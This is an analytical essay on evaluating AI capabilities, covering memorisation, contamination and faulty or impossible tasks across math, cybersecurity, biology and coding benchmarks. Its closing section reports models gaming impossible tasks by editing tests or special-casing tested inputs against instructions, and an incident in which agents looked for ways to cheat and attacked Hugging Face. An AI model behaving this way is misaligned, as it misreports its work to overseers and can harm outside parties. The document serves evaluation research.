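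Lewis and Mitchell also noticed a possible shortcut: the correct story often matched the first one sentence by sentence, while the wrong one didn't. They rewrote the correct stories to remove the resemblance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, but people's fell too, from 78% to 70%, so the resemblance had probably helped both. GPT-4 dropped about 5 points more than people did, which could easily be luck with 18 stories. Someone who had tested only GPT-4 might have taken the full 14-point fall as evidence of memorisation.

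The letter puzzles used alphabets with up to 20 letters out of place, or with symbols instead of letters. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People's scores stayed roughly level as the alphabets became stranger, while GPT-4's fell. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next or previous letter in a scrambled alphabet, so it had understood the new order. On somewhat harder puzzles, though, symbols also caused a large drop in people's scores, so an alteration can make difficult tasks harder for people even if it does no harm on easy ones.

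Lewis and Mitchell rejected the explanation that the models failed because they couldn't count. They argued that to find the letter after *b* in a scrambled alphabet, a solver only has to look at the letter next to it, not work out that *b* is sixth. This is a fair point about how people solve the puzzles, but language models may solve them differently.

A scrambled alphabet is partly a changed version of the task, because the familiar answer is often wrong. A model working from habit should continue *a b c* with *d* even when another letter follows *c* in the new alphabet. An earlier paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), sorted a sample of wrong answers into four kinds. One kind, answers that followed a different but defensible rule, made up 39% of people's errors and 22% of GPT-4's. None of the four kinds separates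 out answers that would have been right in the ordinary alphabet, although counting those would have tested directly for habit.

These model scores are now out of date. Long and colleagues tested five newer models in 2026. On the easier scrambled-alphabet puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% with high reasoning effort and 89.3% with low effort, and Kimi K3 scored 90.5%. They didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet or test any new people, so we can't calculate an excess drop. But scrambling the alphabet can't have lowered GPT-5.4's high-effort score by more than 0.8 points.

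### When the old answer is wrong

The riddle experiment shows most clearly how memory can help on an original riddle and hurt on its changed version. Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave both sets to nine models, ten times each, and gave 100 people three original and three changed riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Changed riddles |
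|---|---|---|
| Models, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The changed riddles were much easier for people, so an honest model should have improved too. Instead, the models' scores fell by 34 points, an excess drop of 64 points. In 90.8% of their errors on the changed riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there.

To measure memory separately, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the changed version (odds ratio 0.76). Added difficulty in the changed riddles would not explain why remembering the original made models less likely to solve them.

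People given the same changed riddles as the models mostly took them literally, although some are odd enough that a solver might reasonably suspect a trick, such as one about what to call a fly with wings. A more serious limitation is that no model used its extended reasoning mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 91% over both sets, usually gave up looking for a trick when there was none, so not all recent models persist in looking for one.

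*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 difficult problems from American school mathematics competitions to make a simple and a hard version of each. Both versions changed the wording as little as possible while changing the answer. The original solution method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the altered problems, and a second student checked each answer.

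In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which happens in a third of the cases where all three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this condition as the same as the three sitting together and answered 1/12.

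OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the original problems, 95% on the simple versions and 78% on the hard ones. Its steady score on the simple versions is good evidence that it had not just memorised final answers. The drop on the hard versions is ambiguous, because those problems are also more difficult and Huang and colleagues did not test people on them. The researchers read 20 of the model's errors and attributed 40% to memorised methods or answers. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 64%, but ordinary mistakes clearly played a large part.

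Their results also include a much clearer case of memorisation, in an older model called MetaMath-13B. Of the 279 originals, 164 came from the part of the public dataset that developers use for training, and 115 from the part reserved for testing:

| MetaMath-13B | Original | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from the training part | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| Problems from the test part | 5.2% | 7.8% |

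The simple changes removed most of the model's score on problems it had probably trained on, but made no real difference to its score on the reserved test problems. If the changes had made the problems harder, both scores should have fallen. The reserved problems therefore help show whether the changes added difficulty, as human solvers do in a solvability check. This comparison is rarely possible for a leading model, because outsiders don't know which problems it trained on. o1-mini doesn't show the same pattern. It lost slightly more on hard versions of the test problems than on hard versions of the training problems.

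### Checking that a rewording is fair

Evaluators can test an altered program by running it against its reference solution, but a person has to check that the answer to a reworded virology question is still correct and that the question is no harder than the original.

Even a mechanical alteration can go wrong. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the last vowel before it. Swapping vowels at random to disguise a Turkish puzzle would make this pattern much harder, perhaps impossible, to spot. Khouja and colleagues therefore kept related vowels together, which required a linguist's knowledge of the solution.

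Expert review works best when it is blind. One group of experts should answer the reworded question without seeing the original or the official answer. If they disagree with the official answer, the rewording has probably changed the meaning. A second group can then compare the two wordings, unlabelled and in random order, and say which is harder. The two Olympiad medallists who checked Khouja's disguised puzzles already knew the originals, and both said this made the new spellings disorienting. Evaluators should also review questions the model got right. Huang and colleagues rechecked every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the official answer, but this misses problems where the model gave the same wrong answer as the official one.

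Experts can also miss difficulty that affects other people. The medallists confirmed that the altered puzzles could still be solved with the same steps and were not significantly harder, yet the online participants scored almost 6 points lower on them. These participants also tended to give up sooner, so they may have made less effort because the text looked stranger. A pilot test with the kind of people who will take the real test can detect this, but it has to be large. If about half the answers are right, measuring a difference to within 5 points takes about 770 independent answers for each version. Khouja's estimate, from 172 people, has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is as large as the effect.

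Evaluators should write several rewordings of each question, because any one of them may be unusually clumsy, and should be careful about using a model to write them. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025), small language models both reworded the questions and answered them, and scores fell on the reworded versions. Navarro Carranza took this as a sign of memorisation or brittleness, but without testing the reworded questions on people, poor rewording is an equally good explanation.

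*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on several rewordings of each question. Models usually did worse on the rewordings than on the originals, but no single rewording consistently helped or hurt. This makes it less likely that a few bad rewordings caused the drop. All the rewordings could still share a weakness, for example if the generator tends to replace precise terms with vague ones. A few rewordings by human experts would help check for this.

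Testing several rewordings also allows more than one kind of score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting a model's average accuracy, how often it gets every wording of a question right, and how often it gets at least one right. GPT-5, for example, averaged 48% on the disguised language puzzles, but only 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted its worst result on each puzzle. Some of that gap is luck, since the worst of six attempts will be below average even if the disguises are equally hard.

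Success on at least one wording matters more in a dangerous capability evaluation than in other evaluations, because a malicious user can keep rephrasing a request. But the chance of succeeding by guessing rises quickly with the number of wordings. A model that guesses independently on five wordings of a four-choice question will get at least one right 76% of the time, so evaluators should compare the result with 76%, not 25%.

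## Comparing public tasks with new and unpublished ones

Rewording a question may not reveal that a model has memorised it, so evaluators can also write new versions. A model that has memorised the public tasks should do worse on new ones of equal difficulty. Matching the difficulty is hard, but people who have seen neither set can help check it.

### GSM1k, a twin for an arithmetic test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that the problems had leaked into training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a new set that Scale AI paid people to write for about $180,000.

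Each writer saw three old problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of the 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed. After a further audit, the team dropped more problems so that the answers in the old and new sets were of similar size, because models do worse with large numbers, which left 1,205 problems.

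Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- Fourteen people who had not written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Nineteen people saw four old problems and one new one, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

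The comparison with older models provides almost no evidence, because one of them, GPT-2, scored below 1% on both sets and could hardly have scored lower. The guessing game is good evidence that the problems look alike, but similar-looking problems can still differ in difficulty. Only the timed test measures difficulty directly, and it was small. If the two rounds were independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.8 problems, so people might solve anywhere from 12% fewer to 27% more new problems than old ones. The test also measured people's speed, while the models' scores measure accuracy, so the two can't be combined in the excess-drop formula.

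The models' results varied widely:

| Model | Old problems | New problems | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

The margin of error on each drop is about 2 points for the strongest models and 4 points for those scoring around 50%. Changing the worked examples in the prompt also shrank the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 6.2 points to 2.3. A DeepSeek mathematics model did 3 points better on the new problems with one prompt and 6 points worse with the other. Patterns across a family of models are therefore more reliable than any single result, and scores in the Phi and Mistral families dropped fairly consistently.

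Even a reliable drop can have causes other than contamination. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the text of the old problems, a rough sign that it had trained on them. Models that generated the text more readily tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not generate the text readily. Its developers may have trained it on similar material or picked the version that scored best on GSM8k. Either would inflate its score even if the problems were never in its training data.

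The absence of a drop also doesn't show that a model never saw the old problems. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop. Its developer is unlikely to have removed the old problems from the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that it was good enough at arithmetic to solve them without relying on memory. If they are right, a small drop shows that the score is a fair measure of the skill, even if the model has seen the old problems.

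Some later models still show a gap. According to *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the openly available SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The 4-billion-parameter version, for example, scored 86.1% on GSM8k and 82.6% on GSM1k. The study assumes that GSM1k could not have been in any training data, but *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that this isn't guaranteed for every model. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Scale initially kept GSM1k private and held back extra problems in case it leaked, but promised to publish everything by June 2025, after which new models could train on it.

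### ExploitBench and its newer version

Cybersecurity has a similar pair of tests, but without the human comparison. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduced the original set of 41 browser flaws. The model gets the source code, the official fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. In May, none of the eight publicly released models fully succeeded on any flaw under the main test conditions, while Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, succeeded on 18.

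Four months later, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 100%. Because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, it also built a version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

| | Original | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20 |
| Target | JavaScript engine | JavaScript engine and official browser releases |
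| Scoring | Best result from five attempts, with partial credit | Rate of full success |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |

The launch page's main results table lists Sol at 5.5% on the newer version. OpenAI attributes this low score to the benchmark's 300-step limit and says Sol reached 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits.

Differences in scoring could account for much of Astra's 61-point gap, so the gap may overstate how much of its score came from memory. Astra's 100% means it fully exploited every flaw at least once in five attempts. Its 39.0% on the new flaws must be an average over repeated attempts, because counting each of the 20 flaws as solved or unsolved would give a multiple of 5%. If Astra had a 39% chance of exploiting each new flaw on every attempt, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on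 the same 39% and always failed on the rest, more attempts would not raise its score. Publishing the best of five attempts for both versions would remove this uncertainty.

The new targets may also be harder. The original test used only the browser's engine, whereas the newer one includes complete browser releases. OpenAI also warns that some of the new flaws may not allow a full attack under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. Sol's score fell by 67 points, about as much as Astra's. The similar drops could mean that the new flaws are harder for everyone, or that both models had trained on the same public write-ups of the old ones.

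There is direct evidence that memory helped Astra at least once, in the task where it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different known one that it recalled. There is also good evidence of skill, because during the newer test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have remembered. It also solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. That benchmark requires working out what a program does without its source code, and its designers wrote the programs privately. SRE-Bench tests a different skill from ExploitBench, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 100% was inflated.

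### What human attempts would add

Lee and Brumley did not measure how often people solve these tasks, but they asked experienced exploit researchers what they expected of Mythos Preview, and the model sometimes got much further. In one case it completed an attack by a route that Lee and the researcher who wrote an existing exploit had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably, so it probably did not copy the published exploit. But experts' predictions about a model are a poor substitute for their own results on the tasks, since experts can be wrong about what is feasible.

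A proper comparison would give browser-security researchers a random mix of old and new flaws, with the same materials as the model and no AI help. Suppose they fully exploited 80% of the old flaws and 30% of the new ones. Astra's drop would exceed theirs by only 11 points, and the natural explanation would be that the new flaws are harder. If they exploited 80% and 75%, Astra's drop would exceed theirs by 56 points, and contamination would be much more plausible. Both calculations assume that evaluators score people and models in the same way on both old and new flaws.

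Evaluators should also record how long each exploit takes. Given enough weeks, good researchers might solve nearly everything in both sets, so the success rates would be similar even if one set were much harder. If the new flaws took people three times as long to exploit, that would still be a strong sign that they were harder.

Specialists may have read write-ups of the old flaws, so evaluators would have to ask about this and exclude the flaws each person knows. The work would also take 183 working weeks if three researchers each spent a week on each of the 61 flaws. Even then, if people solved about half of the flaws, the difference in solve rates between the 41 old flaws and the 20 new ones would have a margin of error of about 27 points. That is precise enough to tell whether this difference explains most of a 61-point gap, but not a 15-point one.

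Bounty records might offer a cheaper estimate. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for each flaw in the original set. If the newer flaws also qualify for the bounty, evaluators could compare how many flaws in each set had a working exploit submitted within, say, 60 days of being fixed. This evidence would be rough, because researchers choose the flaws that look most promising and some of those working recently will have used AI.

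### Splitting one test by date

A simpler approach is to take a single benchmark, with one scoring rule, and compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) did this with 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model had to reproduce each flaw from its repair. The study tested two configurations of its agent:

| Configuration | 58 flaws from before the cutoff | 42 flaws from after it |
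|---|---|---|
| XHigh | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 45.2% |

The researchers first checked that the two groups contained similar proportions of the main types of flaw, including those that depend on precise timing, which are harder to reproduce. This check partly makes up for the lack of human results. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that success was not sensitive to the cutoff. That conclusion is too strong, because the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points and the comparison could easily have missed a large effect of memory.

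*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) made a more cautious comparison. Its 16 attempts at flaws from after a model's cutoff covered only three different flaws, which different models attempted repeatedly. The study therefore reported how many tasks fell on each side of the cutoff, but not an overall success rate for each group.

A split by date can also mislead even when the sample is large, because tasks change over time. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, describes a study in which performance was sometimes higher on items from after the cutoff. Memory can't explain that, so the newer records must have differed in some other way. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a useful standard, which is that someone who sees only the text of a task should be unable to tell which set it came from. On several collections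 split by date, a simple classifier could tell old texts from new ones without using the language model, because the topics and style had changed. Braun considers a set commissioned to resemble an existing one, such as GSM1k, a better match, though still an approximate one. The guessing game that Scale ran with 19 people is a human version of the same test.

Using several models with different training cutoffs could also help. *CyberGym* (2025), a large benchmark of software flaws, compares each model's success on flaws from before and after its cutoff. A flaw from early 2025 might fall before one model's cutoff but after another's. If a model does unusually well on flaws that only it could have seen, the difficulty of those flaws can't be the reason, since both models attempted them. This works best when the models are otherwise similar, because a stronger model may gain more on some kinds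 of flaw than on others.

Recognising a task doesn't always help a model solve it. In *CheckerBench* (2026), models write programs that detect known types of flaw. When the researchers disguised the names in 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the exact flaw in 1% of them, down from 10%, but its success rate fell by only 3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recognition fell from 8% to 1% and its success rate by 2 points. The researchers took this as a sign that familiarity brings limited gains. The effect on the overall score was small, but mainly because the models recognised so few tasks. If Claude's 3-point fall came entirely from the nine or so tasks it no longer recognised, recognition had made the difference between success and failure in about a third of them. With so few tasks, the fall could also be due to chance.

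### Published and unpublished laboratory protocols

OpenAI's biology tests include a pair that differ in whether the underlying material is public. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses common published laboratory protocols. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves, and if they had adapted one from a publication they had to change several steps significantly. In both tests the question describes a procedure containing an error and the failed result, and the model has to explain in a short answer how to fix it. OpenAI gave both tests to scientists with doctorates:

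| | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Published | Unpublished |
| Planted errors | Egregious | Subtle or realistic |
| Questions | 108 | 156, three for each protocol |
| Experts tested | 19 | 12 |
| Experts' 80th percentile | 54% | 36.4% |
| Astra | 41.4% | 48.4% |
| Astra, refusals counted as correct | 45.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored 13 points below the experts' 80th percentile on the published protocols and 12 points above it on the unpublished ones. With those percentiles in place of average human scores, the excess drop from published to unpublished material is about −25 points, or −36 if refusals count as correct. Contamination of the published test should raise this figure, because a model that remembers the correct version of a procedure only has to notice what has changed.

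The contrast between the tests comes mostly from the human experts, who found the unpublished questions much harder. Astra's scores differ by only 7 points, with a margin of error of at least 12, so on their own they show little difference between the tests.

That does not prove that Astra is better at unfamiliar problems. The two tests also differ in the kind of error and in who took them, and a small group of experts set each threshold. The unpublished procedures may include practices specific to one laboratory, which would handicap a specialist from elsewhere more than a model that has read about many laboratories. Converting ProtocolQA from multiple choice to short answers may also have left some questions with several reasonable fixes, only one of which earns credit. Astra would lose points on these if it tended to suggest a different fix from the experts.

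These results are also compatible with some contamination, since Astra might remember a few of the published protocols and still do badly on the rest. But the scores are evidence against the simple explanation that Astra does well on TroubleshootingBench because it remembers public protocols. As with the GSM8k problems, an unpublished test can also influence a model indirectly if a developer uses the results to choose between versions.

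Evaluators could separate these explanations by planting obvious and subtle errors in both published and unpublished protocols, then giving all four combinations to the same experts and models. Contamination should help a model on published protocols with either kind of error. If Astra did relatively well on subtle errors whether or not the protocol was published, the type of error would explain the present result. The experiment would need only harmless procedures.

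SecureBio tested Astra on its Virology Capabilities Test and on a second version, VCT-v2. Astra scored 57.8% on the first and 57.7% on the second, excluding questions it refused. If VCT-v2 contains new questions that experts find as hard as the old ones, the similar scores are good evidence that memorisation did not inflate the first. Without that comparison of difficulty for experts, VCT-v2 could be easier, which could offset a drop in Astra's performance on new questions.

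### When recall is itself dangerous

One objection to all these comparisons is that an attacker can use an exploit whether the model worked it out or recalled it from training data. If Astra can recall a working exploit for an old flaw, anyone still running the affected software is at risk. Excluding that ability from the score would understate the danger.

This objection is right for attacks on outdated software, and it is even stronger because ExploitBench requires more than reciting an exploit. The grader runs each attack several times with different memory layouts, so an attack that relies on copied addresses fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such fixed values, and none earned credit. They mostly saw models recall general techniques and apply them to the specific flaw, as human researchers do. This recall is part of the skill, and an evaluation that tried to remove it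 would measure an ability that no human expert has.

Recalling an exploit is a narrower capability than writing one. A recalled exploit fails on patched systems, and recalling it is little evidence that the model could exploit a new flaw. It may also be of little help to attackers who could have downloaded the same exploit, although a model that adapts and runs it automatically still saves them time and reduces the expertise they need.

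The memorised answer to a proxy question is usually of little use to an attacker. Knowing the official fix for an error that a test author planted in a common protocol doesn't help anyone build a weapon, just as reciting published fixes from the programming benchmark SWE-bench doesn't repair anything new. Success on proxy questions is supposed to predict success on problems outside the test, but it doesn't when the model has memorised the answers. If the answer is itself useful to an attacker, however, the test should also measure recall, because a model that has memorised a dangerous fact can pass it on.

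Evaluators therefore need to decide which threat they are assessing before they decide which kinds of recall to exclude:

| Threat | What recall contributes | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outdated software | A remembered exploit may work as it is | Success on public flaws, by any route |
| Attacks on up-to-date, well-defended software | Old exploits fail, but general techniques still help | Recent flaws, and flaws nobody has found before |
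| A novice making a known biological threat | Remembered methods may help, but a search might find them too | Unpublished troubleshooting problems, and trials against ordinary tools |
| An expert designing a new biological threat | Known results may not carry over to new designs | Predictions of unpublished experimental results |

How much each of Astra's results matters depends on which of OpenAI's capability levels is being assessed. The Critical level in cybersecurity concerns unknown flaws or new kinds of attack on well-defended systems, so remembered exploits for repaired flaws should count for very little. Astra's 39.0% on recent flaws and its discovery of unknown ones are more relevant to that level than its 100%. The 100% matters more for the High level, which includes automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, some of which will be running old software.

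The same choice affects how evaluators mark a single attempt. When Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and used one it remembered instead, ExploitBench still counted the attack as a success. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark of 869 tasks, uses an AI judge to reject successes that rely on a flaw other than the intended one. That rule is sensible for testing whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but it would reject a successful break-in if evaluators wanted to know whether the model can break into an old browser.

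OpenAI designed one of its Critical-level biology tests to address this problem. The test uses unpublished measurements of how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Because the protein is well studied, OpenAI gives the model the results for about half of the variants and keeps the best-known variants out of the half it has to predict. The model can still reason from published findings it remembers, as a scientist would, but it is much less likely to recall the answer itself.

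## Finding tasks that nobody can solve honestly

Some tasks can't be solved honestly, however skilled the solver, because they leave out necessary information. For example, a programming task may require a function to have a particular name without giving that name, or a laboratory question may omit the one observation that distinguishes two explanations. The comparisons so far depend on the original tasks not having this problem.

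When this happens by accident, a developer comparing scores can mistake a weaker model for the more capable one. Suppose that 20 of a test's 100 tasks are impossible. An honest model that solves 90% of the other 80 scores 72%. A weaker model solves only 75% of those 80, which gives it 60 tasks, but it has also memorised the published answers to 15 of the impossible ones, so it scores 75%.

Evaluators can also include impossible tasks on purpose, because any pass must then come from a leak, a trick, a fault in the scoring or, on multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess. Hardly anyone writes a working program by luck, so even one pass on a programming task needs an explanation. A model that would pass a tenth of such tasks has an 88% chance of passing at least one in a set of 20, but passing none of the 20 is still compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 14%.

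### How engineers screened SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented accidental case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 with the designers of the original SWE-bench. It was both a general coding test and a dangerous capability evaluation, because OpenAI used it to track whether models could act autonomously, then a risk category in its Preparedness Framework.

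Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the original fix, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It does not see the tests used to grade its change, which come from the original fix. Some of these tests failed before that fix and passed afterwards, and others check that the rest of the project still works.

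Building a benchmark this way saves work, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every reasonable one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion it couldn't see.

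OpenAI had 93 Python developers read 1,699 of the original tasks. The developers first had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI engineers had labelled. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how incomplete the description was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, or flagged another major problem, OpenAI dropped the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the 540 or so that remained.

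GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. The new set was somewhat easier, which could explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as we would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The developers judged whether the tasks were fair but did not have to solve them. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve less than 100% of the tasks but gave no measured figure.

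### What the screening missed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

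| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three problems, and the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |
| Any material fault | 59.4% | |

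That makes 82 faulty tasks, about one in six of the benchmark, and all of them had been approved by three reviewers in 2024. An earlier review by Epoch AI had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. If no honest model could pass any of the 82, and all the other tasks were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models were already scoring close to that.

The real ceiling could be higher or lower. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model may occasionally guess an unstated function name. But the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed tests so lax that wrong solutions pass, and impossible tasks that o3 reliably passed from memory. The 59.4% figure also does not apply to the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

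### Remembering what the task leaves out

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them concerned Django, a framework for building websites. The tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

To look for similar memories, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and had 15 turns to get a model to reveal what it remembered. One judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

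All three models could recite details of some original fixes. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of one task's description and produced the exact condition the developers had added to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier (the project's name and a number) and gave details of the description and the fix.

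The Gemini result is the most convincing, because nobody could work out a code change from a number. GPT-5.2 had a hint about the problem, and a good engineer might have written a similar line without seeing the fix. Giving engineers the same hints would show how much of each fix people can guess. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could recite, so the extent of memorisation is unclear.

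Faulty tests on their own would lower the scores of all honest models. A memorised fix to a sound task makes no difference if the model could have solved the task anyway. The two problems are worse together, because a model that has memorised the fix can meet a requirement that no reader could infer. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Once strong models solve nearly all the sound tasks, the differences between their scores may mostly reflect which fixes they have memorised. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

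A human run could help establish how many of the 31 passes came from memory. Some engineers would attempt the tasks as written, and others would get one extra sentence stating the hidden requirement. The results might look like this invented example:

| | As written | With the requirement stated |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5% | 70% |
| Honest model | 5% | 80% |
| Model that remembers the fixes | 60% | 80% |

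The engineers' jump from 5% to 70% would show that the obstacle was the missing sentence, not the difficulty of the code. An honest model should improve about as much. The engineers would need to be unfamiliar with the later versions of these projects, because anyone who has used Django 4.1 may remember `edit_only` too.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but it also takes them from the history of real projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it as well and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

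An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of these several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from details a competent engineer would infer from nearby files. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

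In parallel, five trained software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The human reviewers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Such faults inflate scores, and an audit that starts from models' failures, as the SWE-bench Verified audit did, is likely to miss them.

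Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks. If OpenAI had mixed in some unflagged tasks, it could have estimated how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often engineers call a sound task broken when they expect to find a fault.

The results also suggest that many "broken" tasks are not impossible. Excluding tasks with lax tests, the engineers found faults in about 25% of the benchmark and the agents in about 23%. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%, yet the best actual score was 80.3%. Memorization could explain some of the difference, although OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had recited a complete fix. Models can also guess an unstated requirement from a project's conventions. If engineers who had never seen the fixes attempted these tasks, their pass rate would show how often such guesses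 succeed.

### Making tasks impossible on purpose

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately introduced the same kind of fault. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the specification. One kind of alteration makes a single expected answer wrong. For example, one task is to count certain integers in a range, and the altered test requires 3 when the correct count is 2. The other kind keeps the original test and adds a new one that requires a different answer to the same question.

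The models could read and edit the tests, but were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if the two disagreed, so a pass meant that the model had broken the rules. GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer, and about half of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only about 3% of the tasks in which a test expected a wrong answer. More capable models generally passed more often, though the newer Claude models passed less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that checked for the tested case and handled it differently.

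Cheating rates depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest. A model with a low rate under one set of instructions may therefore still cheat under others. GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks also fell, from 54% to 9%, when it could ask for human intervention and end the task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents, many of which had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and ended up attacking the AI company Hugging Face.

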